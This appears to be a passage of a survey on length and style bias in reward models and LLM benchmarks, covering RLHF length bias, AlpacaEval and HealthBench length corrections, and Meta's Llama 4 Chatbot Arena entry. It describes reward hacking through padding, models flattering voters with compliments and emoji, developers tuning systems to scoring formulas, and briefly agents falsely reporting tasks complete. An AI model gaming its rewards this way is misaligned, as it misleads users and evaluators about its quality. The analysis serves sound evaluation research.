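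Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions for each training pair over several passes through the data, to see how a small imbalance became a strong preference. On most pairs the predictions never became confident, which suggests that the models did not learn what made one answer better. Where the predictions did become confident, they nearly always favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. The models seem to have learned the one easy pattern, that longer answers tend to win, and applied it everywhere.

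This explains why rebalancing the data gave uneven results. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. For WebGPT, the correlation with length vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had evidently learned little apart from length. For RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Rebalancing clearly succeeded only for Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any training, and beat those from standard training 57% of the time.

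Another change to the data trained the reward model to score even a rejected answer above a good answer to a different question. This raised the win rate to 58% on Stack, made no real difference on WebGPT and lowered it to 44% on RLCD. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage worked less well. Rescaling the rewards cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 128 tokens with almost no drop in win rate, but it lowered the win rate on the other two collections. Penalizing length or ignoring long answers often stopped the reward from rising at all.

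A reward model trained to prefer harmless answers tended to favor shorter ones, with a correlation of about −0.3 between length and reward, and training against it did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless. Whether reinforcement learning lengthens answers therefore depends on what the reward model has learned from its data.

### When the longer answer is better

Annotators may have had good reason to choose the longer answer, and Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate. Lambert notes that ordinary Chatbot Arena users keep preferring longer, complete answers.

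Two samples from WebGPT models show that training improved one answer while adding some padding, and made another mostly padding. Asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the untrained model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent several sentences on glass, cups, salt and sand. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the untrained model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long paragraph that brought in medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

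The binning experiment shows that rewards rose because answers became longer, but not whether the extra sentences were useful. The win rates do not settle this either, because the annotators were language models that, as the researchers point out, may have shared the bias toward length. The experiments do show that the learned reward added very little beyond what a rule that ignored content achieved, so even if every extra sentence was useful, little of that was due to the reward model.

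The RLCD data weaken the objection in one respect, because they had the largest length imbalance of the three datasets even though no annotator chose between the answers. A model prompted to be helpful wrote longer answers than one prompted to be unhelpful, and the reward model learned to score longer answers higher.

### Reward models in 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model from 2023 and four recent ones, including the leader of a public ranking. Each school mathematics problem in the test had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the original and padded correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

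| Reward model | Prefers the concise correct answer to the incorrect one | Prefers the padded correct answer to the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model did no better than chance until the correct answer was padded. The newer ones had the opposite fault, and one lost 25 points when the correct answer was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for length, and the curation seems to have gone too far. However, a small language model did the padding, so some of the drop may reflect mistakes it introduced.

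The researchers reduced both faults without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activity separately over padded and concise answers, treated the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed it before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B then scored the padded correct answer higher 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%.

Outside mathematics, the recent reward models may still slightly favour longer answers. Among 64 answers to the same general prompt, the correlation between reward and length ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, compared with the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. But the correlation for the 2023 model was only 0.17 on the same test, so much of the difference probably comes from the prompts and the model that wrote the answers rather than from improvements in reward models.

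Other tests suggest that the preference has become harder to detect. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured how often reward models picked the better of two answers. FsfairX, from 2024, was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For INF, a model ten times as large, the figures were 96.7% and 95.7%, so length appeared to make almost no difference. On a second benchmark, which varies the style of the answers more deliberately, INF was right 92.8% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 52.4% when the incorrect one did.

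That benchmark does not isolate length, but length appears to be a large part of the problem, at least for FsfairX. Subtracting an estimate of length's contribution to the model's scores raised its accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the correct answer was more elaborate, so the correction mostly reversed the bias.

Shinoda and colleagues then used the uncorrected reward models to label preference data and trained two chat models, Llama and Gemma, on the labels. Training with INF's labels made Llama's answers 12% longer and Gemma's 27% longer, even though INF was almost equally accurate on longer and shorter answers. Training with labels from GRM, a small reward model with an even smaller accuracy gap, lengthened them by 11% and 18%. Some of the extra text may have been useful, since both chat models also won more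 comparisons judged by GPT-4, even after a correction for length.

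## Benchmarks that correct their scores for length: AlpacaEval and HealthBench

A developer who cannot stop a judge from favouring long answers can correct the scores afterwards by estimating how much they rise with length and subtracting that amount. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of general chat ability, added such a correction in 2024, and OpenAI now applies one to its medical benchmark, HealthBench. AlpacaEval's correction is still a good introduction to the method, although the models it ranked in 2024 are obsolete.

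### How asking for detail raised AlpacaEval scores

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of an early chatbot called Alpaca. The tested model and a fixed reference model each answer every instruction. A judge model compares the two answers and gives the probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the reference model and the judge.

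AlpacaEval randomised the order in which the judge saw the two answers but did not control for length, because the people in its data also preferred longer answers. This became a problem once AlpacaEval turned into a public ranking, since developers could exploit the judge's preference for length far more than a human reader's.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model could gain from one extra line in its prompt. They asked models either to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers beat its ordinary ones 22.9% of the time, while its verbose answers beat them 64.3% of the time. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when it was asked for detail.

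### The length-controlled win rate

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would have been if the tested model's answers had been as long as the reference model's. They first fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a sum of terms into a probability, to the judge's verdicts:

probability that the tested answer wins = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

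Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a sum of zero gives a probability of 50%.

The model term is a single number for how much stronger or weaker the tested model is than the reference. The instruction term allows for the difficulty of each instruction, since the reference model may be much better at coding, for example, than at other tasks. The length term is

φ × tanh(d/s),

where d is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this pair of models. The tanh function climbs steeply at first and then levels off near 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth.

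The second step is to set d to zero. The length term disappears, and the formula gives a new probability for each instruction. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose that the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the reference has a 66% chance of winning, and an answer two standard deviations longer has a 69% chance. Without the length term, the chance is 55%. Length therefore accounts for 11 of the 16 percentage points by which the first answer's chance exceeds 50%.

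The length-corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and swapping the two models turns 55% into 45%. Dubois and colleagues fitted the model and length terms separately for each tested model, so adding a new model does not change existing scores.

| Model | Win rate, concise → verbose | Gap | Length-controlled win rate, concise → verbose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
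| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 → 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 → 23.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 → 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 → 33.8 | 12.2 |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, it only reduced the gap between concise and verbose answers from 15.2 points to 12.1, although it also raised the model's score, so the gap shrank more in relative terms. The correction may have been too weak for Claude, or the request for detail may have made its answers better as well as longer, in which case some of the gap should remain. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the win rates alone.

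Dubois and colleagues checked AlpacaEval's ranking against Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with the length correction, where 1 would mean the same order. The p-value was 0.07, so the increase could be due to chance. Two simpler corrections gave slightly lower correlations. Dividing the win rate by a function of length gave 0.96, and averaging separately over longer and shorter answers gave 0.95.

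Human voters on Chatbot Arena also like long answers, and its operators later added a style correction. The corrected ranking's closer agreement with the Arena therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than the voters did, but it cannot show that the ranking is free of length bias.

The length correction changed some models' rankings considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the reference model's, rose 20 places. A tuned version of the open model Mistral fell eight places. Its entry used the best of 16 answers to each instruction, and these were 28% longer than the reference model's. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length. However, RLHF on preference data could have lengthened their answers even if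 nobody was tuning them for AlpacaEval.

Dubois and colleagues also found that developers could still game the corrected rate to some extent by tampering with a model's answers after it had written them.

Another limitation is that the correction compares answers as if they were equally long, which makes sense if extra length is only padding. But if a longer answer wins because it includes a fact the shorter one lacks, the regression may attribute the win to length and remove it from the score.

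### HealthBench and its criteria

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations. Each conversation has a rubric, and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion rather than comparing it with a reference answer. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

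One of the questions, which *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces, comes from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone and who wants to fix their posture. Three of its criteria are:

- 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture
- 6 points for advising the user to text less and call more
- minus 5 points for failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse

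The score is the sum of the points awarded, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer with only the posture instructions would score (9 − 5)/15, or 27%. Adding a sentence about phone calls would raise the score to 67%, and also adding a warning about worsening symptoms would raise it to 100%. The negative criterion also rewards adding text, because it penalizes an omission.

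Longer answers would tend to score higher on this rubric even if the judge had no preference for length. The model cannot see the criteria, so the more topics its answer covers, the more criteria it is likely to meet. Some additions will be as useful as the warning, but others will be closer to the advice about phone calls, which earns slightly more. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error that a negative criterion penalizes, but on average they gain more points than they lose.

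### OpenAI's length adjustment

OpenAI therefore reports adjusted scores, calculated as

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000 characters),

where s is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant c differs between versions of the benchmark. HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus are variants of the original. HealthBench Professional is a newer set of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the penalties in points out of 100, and the last column below follows from them.

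| Benchmark | c | Points lost per 500 extra characters | Extra characters that cost one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 0.0000294 | 1.47 | 340 |
| HealthBench | 0.0000598 | 2.99 | 167 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0000784 | 3.92 | 128 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.0000040 | 0.20 | 2,500 |

HealthBench Professional and HealthBench Hard both deduct points from answers over 2,000 characters. A 4,400-character answer loses 7.1 points on Professional, and a 4,100-character answer loses 16.5 on Hard. Each benchmark adds points at the same rate for answers under 2,000 characters. Taken literally, the formula would give a blank answer on HealthBench Hard a 15.7-point bonus, though the answer would then lose points for every warning it failed to give.

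OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains how the penalties were set. The company ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to their scores against answer length, so the constant c is the average gain in score those models got from writing more. If a model adds 500 characters to its answers on HealthBench Professional, its corrected score rises only if its raw score rises by more than 1.47 points.

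A verbosity setting changes more than length, however, because a model that writes more also includes more facts. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on their own Chinese-language medical benchmark. They asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers, and found that the score rose by about 2.9 points for every 500 additional characters. This is close to OpenAI's figure for HealthBench, but the rates are not directly comparable because a Chinese character carries more information than a letter. Zhao and colleagues note that their slope combines the effects of length and content, so they use length-adjusted scores only to check how much the results depend on length. Adjusting the scores of ten models left their ranking on real laboratory reports unchanged and moved only a few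 of them in the ranking on simpler scenarios.

### Raw and adjusted scores in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives both scores for five of the company's models. The table lists each model's raw score, adjusted score and average answer length in characters.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 → 51.8 (3,818) | 33.8 → 31.5 (2,289) |
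| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 → 55.7 (3,389) | 31.4 → 32.0 (1,923) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 → 57.7 (3,618) | 34.3 → 32.7 (2,199) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 → 60.5 (3,228) | 31.1 → 33.1 (1,751) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 → 64.7 (3,185) | 34.2 → 36.6 (1,697) |

On HealthBench Professional, adjusting for length does not change the order of the models. GPT-6 Astra scores 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 before the adjustment, and its answers are 17% shorter, so longer answers cannot explain the improvement.

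On HealthBench Hard, the ranking depends heavily on the length adjustment. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest raw score of the five models but the second-highest adjusted score. On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra scores below GPT-5.5 before the adjustment (56.9 against 58.4) and above it afterward (58.3 against 56.5).

Correcting for length can now raise a model's score if its answers are short. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August 2026 averaged 1,450 characters per answer on HealthBench Hard, and the correction raised its score from 27.1 to 31.4.

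OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing the strongest models because it believes the original HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides further progress. In OpenAI's internal testing, gains on the Professional version also predicted gains on held-out tests much better than gains on the original did.

### MDIA: writing the penalty into the prompt

Once OpenAI had published the formula, other developers could tune their systems to it. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical assistant that the company TietAI built on Google's Gemini models. Several agents divide the work of researching a question, reasoning about it, writing the answer and checking it. Version 1.0.50 scored 61.7 on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Its answers averaged 4,383 characters, so the penalty lowered its score by about seven points.

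For version 1.0.53, Cruz and Rey-Blanco wrote a length range into the prompts. The writing agent aimed for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the checking agent trimmed the body of the answer to at most 3,000. The researchers also instructed the agents to cut introductions, filler and headings over single sentences, and to keep every drug dose, warning sign and possible diagnosis. The average length fell to 2,789 characters, and the score rose to 62.7, the system's best result.

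Both scores include the length penalty, so we can add it back to estimate what the judge awarded before the adjustment.

| | Version 1.0.50 | Version 1.0.53 | Change, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 | −1,594 |
| Adjusted score | 61.7 | 62.7 | +1.1 |
| Length penalty | 7.0 | 2.3 | −4.7 |
| Estimated unadjusted score | 68.7 | 65.0 | −3.6 |

The shorter answers earned fewer rubric points, but the score still rose because the length penalty shrank by more. The true drop in rubric points may be closer to three points. About 80 answers in each version scored zero, and if scores could not go below zero, some of the penalty on those answers would have had no effect.

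A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the new version 65.9, down from 67.7. (A footnote in the paper reverses these figures, but the results tables show a fall.) Cruz and Rey-Blanco interpret the results as a disagreement between the judges about length. However, GPT-5.4 also seems to have given the shorter answers fewer points before the penalty, so the judges probably agreed.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the cuts preserved the clinical content, citing a fall in the number of answers scoring zero from 83 to 80. This is weak evidence, because a smaller penalty alone could have lifted three poor answers above zero.

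The shorter answers may still be better for clinicians, since a busy doctor might gladly give up a few minor details to avoid reading another 1,600 characters. By OpenAI's estimate, cutting 1,594 characters should lower a typical model's score by 4.7 points. MDIA's score fell by only 3.6, so its cuts did slightly less damage than average. But no clinician compared the two versions, and the 1.1-point gain after adjusting for length is small when each score has a standard error of about 2.3.

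OpenAI does not describe the penalty in its own models' prompts, so they cannot read the target length during the test the way MDIA's agents could. Training can still teach them to aim for that length. The average answer on the original HealthBench fell from 2,313 characters for GPT-5.5 to 1,760 for GPT-6 Astra. The system card gives no reason for the change, which could come from the penalty or from a general effort to make answers shorter.

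### Answers that need their length

Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the penalty treats every character beyond 2,000 alike. A clinician may need references, explanations and warnings about a patient's other conditions, all of which add length. They suggest that clinicians should check how quality changes with length, that the penalty might level off for longer answers, and that it should not count references or supplementary material.

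Their own results suggest that a straight line poorly describes the relationship between length and score. MDIA's answers averaged 47 points when they were under 2,000 characters, 68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 71 between 4,000 and 5,000. Most of the increase came between the first two groups. But each group contained answers to different questions, and some of the short answers may have failed for other reasons, so these averages don't show how lengthening a particular answer would change its score.

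The length penalty leaves room for content that the rubric rewards. On HealthBench Professional, a warning that earns 5% of a question's points improves the score unless it takes more than 1,700 characters. On HealthBench Hard, the limit is about 640 characters, which is enough for a substantial paragraph. If a question requires 4,000 characters, every complete answer of that length loses the same 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional, so the penalty doesn't change their order.

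The objection is much stronger for useful material that no criterion mentions. The length adjustment subtracts 0.4 points for a 150-character reference on HealthBench Professional and 1.2 on HealthBench Hard, and the reference adds no points unless the rubric has a criterion for citing a source. A developer tuning a model to the adjusted score would therefore have a reason to remove references, even if doctors used them to check the answers.

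A single rate also has to suit models very different from those OpenAI used to estimate it. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas HealthBench applies the same penalty to all of them. *MeditronFO* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Its developers trained the open model Apertus-70B further on medical data, and the model's average HealthBench answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Its raw score, with the language model Gemma as the judge, rose by 10.0 points. After the developers adjusted for length at OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional, 1.47 points per 500 characters, the gain was 4.6 points.

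OpenAI's rate for the original HealthBench, the set they were using, is 2.99. At that rate, the correction for extra length subtracts 10.8 points, which turns the gain into a loss of just under one point. On HealthBench Hard, a reported gain of 6.0 points also becomes a loss of about 0.6. OpenAI's rates may not be right for Apertus, since they come from different models. Running Apertus at several verbosity settings, before and after the medical training, would show how much of the 10-point gain the model could have got by writing more.

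## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval and HealthBench use language models as judges, while Chatbot Arena relies on votes from the public. In April 2025, Meta advertised a very high Chatbot Arena rank for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. The episode shows that a developer can raise its rank by tuning a model to human votes, and also just by testing many versions.

### How votes become a rating

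Visitors to the Arena write their own prompts, then choose between two anonymous answers or declare a tie. The site began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns preference data into a reward model. Each model gets a rating, and

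chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 20 points means winning 53% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. The software looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes, so two models can be compared through shared opponents even if they have never met.

### The model on the leaderboard and the model people could download

The high-ranking model was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* places it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Skila AI gives its rating as 1,417. That fits a copy of the leaderboard from early April on Hugging Face, which lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,440 and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o at 1,406.

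The version of Maverick that anyone could download did much worse. Skila AI puts it in 32nd place, and AI News reports that several older models outperformed it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta had disclosed that the model was "experimental", and the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta did not tell readers that the result belonged to a different model from the one it released for free. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was a "chat optimized version we experimented with". In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, the Arena replied that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

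It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) says the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, and often used emoticons. A reader commenting on the blog thezvi complained that it was hard to find an answer that didn't open with a compliment such as "That's a very insightful question!" Surge AI, a company that sells evaluation data, says that when someone asked for the time, the model offered several bulleted options with bold text and emoji. A chatbot without a clock needs only one sentence to say it can't tell the time. According to Digital Watch, users of the public version soon noticed that it lacked this expressive style.

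These are impressions from reading the battles, and some come from people who were already annoyed. Running both versions on the same prompts and counting words, emoji and compliments would show how large the difference was.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported the interview in January 2026. LeCun was about to start his own company and may have held a grudge, but his remark about different models agrees with what Meta had already said about the Arena entry.

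### Picking the best of 27 versions

A company could also raise its rating without tuning anything, because the Arena let providers test versions anonymously and did not require them to publish every score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering about two million battles. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google in a separate scrape of battles between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that read images.

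Suppose Meta's 27 versions were all equally good, and each rating had a standard error of 10 points because votes were limited. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-rated version would appear, on average, 20 points better than it was. This apparent gain grows slowly with the number of versions and is proportional to the standard error.

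| Equally good versions tested | Apparent lead of the best, standard error 10 | Apparent lead of the best, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, each rating's standard error was close to 11, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable.

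They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This gap is harder to attribute to chance, though the margins of error were wide enough that the true gap could be much smaller.

The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so their audit shows that Meta had the opportunity to publish the best of 27, but not how Meta chose which version to publish.

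### The Arena's reply

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test versions before release, under a policy public since March 2024, and that larger laboratories test more because they build more. It also objected to the size of the claimed effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the benefit of private testing. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the body of the paper gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's own simulation, using real battle data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

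The two sides were measuring different things. In early April 2025, models with 4,000 to 5,000 votes had margins of error of roughly 8 points, which means a standard error of about 4. With 3,000 votes, the standard error would be a little over 5. According to the table, testing 50 identical versions would then produce a gain of 11 or 12 points, which matches what the Arena found. To gain 50 points from 20 versions, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce with that many votes. Most of that gain has to come from real differences between the versions.

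The Arena makes this distinction in *Feedback on Figure 7* and argues that only the chance part is a problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The chance part also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a rating is 20 points too high after 3,000 test votes, pooling those votes with 3,000 new ones halves the error, and using only the new votes removes it.

That is a good answer to the charge of overfitting, but it does not help if the real differences between versions are in charm. Suppose the 27 versions' true appeal to voters has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error of each score is 10. The winner then appears about 45 points better than the average version. About 36 of those points are real, meaning they would appear again with new voters, and only 9 are luck. But a company's final candidates usually share most of their knowledge, so much of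 what separates them may be length, formatting and tone. New votes would come from the same sort of people, so they would confirm the friendliest version's lead.

Private testing also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. To test the effect of such data, they trained models on mixtures containing either no Arena data or 70%. With the 70% mixture, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed little benefit. The Arena objects that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The objection is fair, but a large gain on ArenaHard with little benefit elsewhere is still what one would expect from fitting a model to one evaluation.

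### Taking style out of the rating

The Arena had begun to correct for style before Llama 4 appeared. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the rating model, for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They published the method in late August through LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site. It becomes

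chance that A beats B = logistic(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, each z measures a difference in style, and each γ measures how much that difference sways voters. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens matter little in an answer of 500 tokens but a lot in an answer of 20. Suppose, for illustration, that γ for length is 0.5. If A's answer is twice as long as B's, z is one third, and A would win 54% of the time even if the two models were equally strong. The extra length is worth 29 points on the Arena's scale, and the corrected ratings leave those points out.

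Unlike AlpacaEval, the Arena fits one set of four style effects to all models' battles, and length had by far the largest effect. After the correction for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models whose high ranks had puzzled people, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

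Like AlpacaEval's correction, the regression can remove credit for useful length, such as the working in a step-by-step solution. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials, which would mean showing voters the same content at different lengths.

None of the four terms measures compliments or emoji. After Llama 4's release, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added the number of emoji and a label for tone to the regression. A Google model classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these additions, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose. At least some of Maverick's rating was therefore associated with its tone and use of emoji, although a cheerful answer may also be a better one.

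Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A positive tone still helped when Chen and colleagues left formatting out of the regression. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, so voters weren't simply rewarding niceness. Arena attributes this result to prompts such as "Roast me", which ask for an insult.

### The rules in 2026

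Style control has since become the default view of the main text ranking, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracked it in October 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the operators left style control off the web search ranking in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 they also corrected for voters' tendency, in one type of battle, to favour the answer on the left and to favour models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

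Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a provider that wants a score published at an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Since September 2025, a model first tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" label after its release until it receives enough new votes. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let a provider choose the standing instructions for a public model under test, which could include a request to be warm and chatty. This option does not appear in the October text.

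Companies may still test several private versions, and the Arena shares the results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit each provider to perhaps three versions at a time. The new rules address the swapped model and lucky scores, but a company can still release the version that voters find most charming.

The Arena has also moved partly away from votes. In June 2026 it opened a ranking for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) based on signs such as whether users download the files or have to ask again. One measure, Steerability, at first recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and one that was right the first time earned nothing. In September the operators changed the score to count every turn they could judge. In October they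 added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and falsely reporting that a task is complete.

### Keeping part of the test secret

Another way to discourage tuning is to leave developers unsure what the test will contain. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, analyses this as a game. Society cares about a large set of tasks, but the evaluator knows only some of them. The developer, who often has more money and better internal tests, knows some that the evaluator does not.

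If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer's best plan is to do well on average across everything that might come up. A developer who thinks the list is broader than it is will even prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of, so an evaluator can get broader effort by revealing less.

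How well this works depends on what the developer expects. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4 × B × T,

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. T runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's expectations differ from what society needs. The loss can never exceed B in any case, so the guarantee means something only when T is below 0.25.

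The benefit also wears off. A score from a single task is too noisy for a leaderboard, but every additional task gives the developer more information about the evaluator's list. If the developer begins with the right expectations and the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds from a biased list, the bound becomes

4 × B × kt/(kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks society cares about. With 400 such tasks and 10 drawn each time, it guarantees nothing by the fourteenth round. Truong and colleagues' remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding the gaps in its list, for example through users' complaints, and to fill them. In their simulations, based on questions from the MMLU-Pro examination set, the loss rose at first and then fell when the evaluator did this. Without it, the loss kept growing. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit.

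Random questions alone would not have stopped the experimental Maverick from scoring well. Strangers write the Arena's prompts, so companies already can't know the next one, but they can easily predict that voters will like long, cheerful answers. Truong and colleagues note that the site is vulnerable to its users' biases. Their definition of a task covers any instrument that measures a model, so an evaluator could vary the scorer as well as the question. If voters marked some answers and subject experts checked the facts in others, a developer who didn't know which to expect would have less reason to train its model to flatter.

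### The case for counting friendliness

The voters' choices are defensible. They didn't know which company's model had written which answer, and they chose the one they liked. For someone who is chatting or wants a birthday poem, a warm reply may be a better reply. On this view, the uncorrected rating accurately measures what people enjoy, and removing style from it discards something they care about. Li and colleagues accept that style is part of what people prefer, and they present style control as a way to see style and substance separately.

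This is a reasonable objection to treating every point gained by tone as an error. But a vote records only one overall choice, and a voter who can't check the facts may be choosing on tone alone. Surge AI gives an example in which voters preferred an answer containing an invented line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The company also disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. Random votes between two answers would produce about the same rate of disagreement, so the figure depends heavily on how Surge selected the votes. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that free ratings are flawed.

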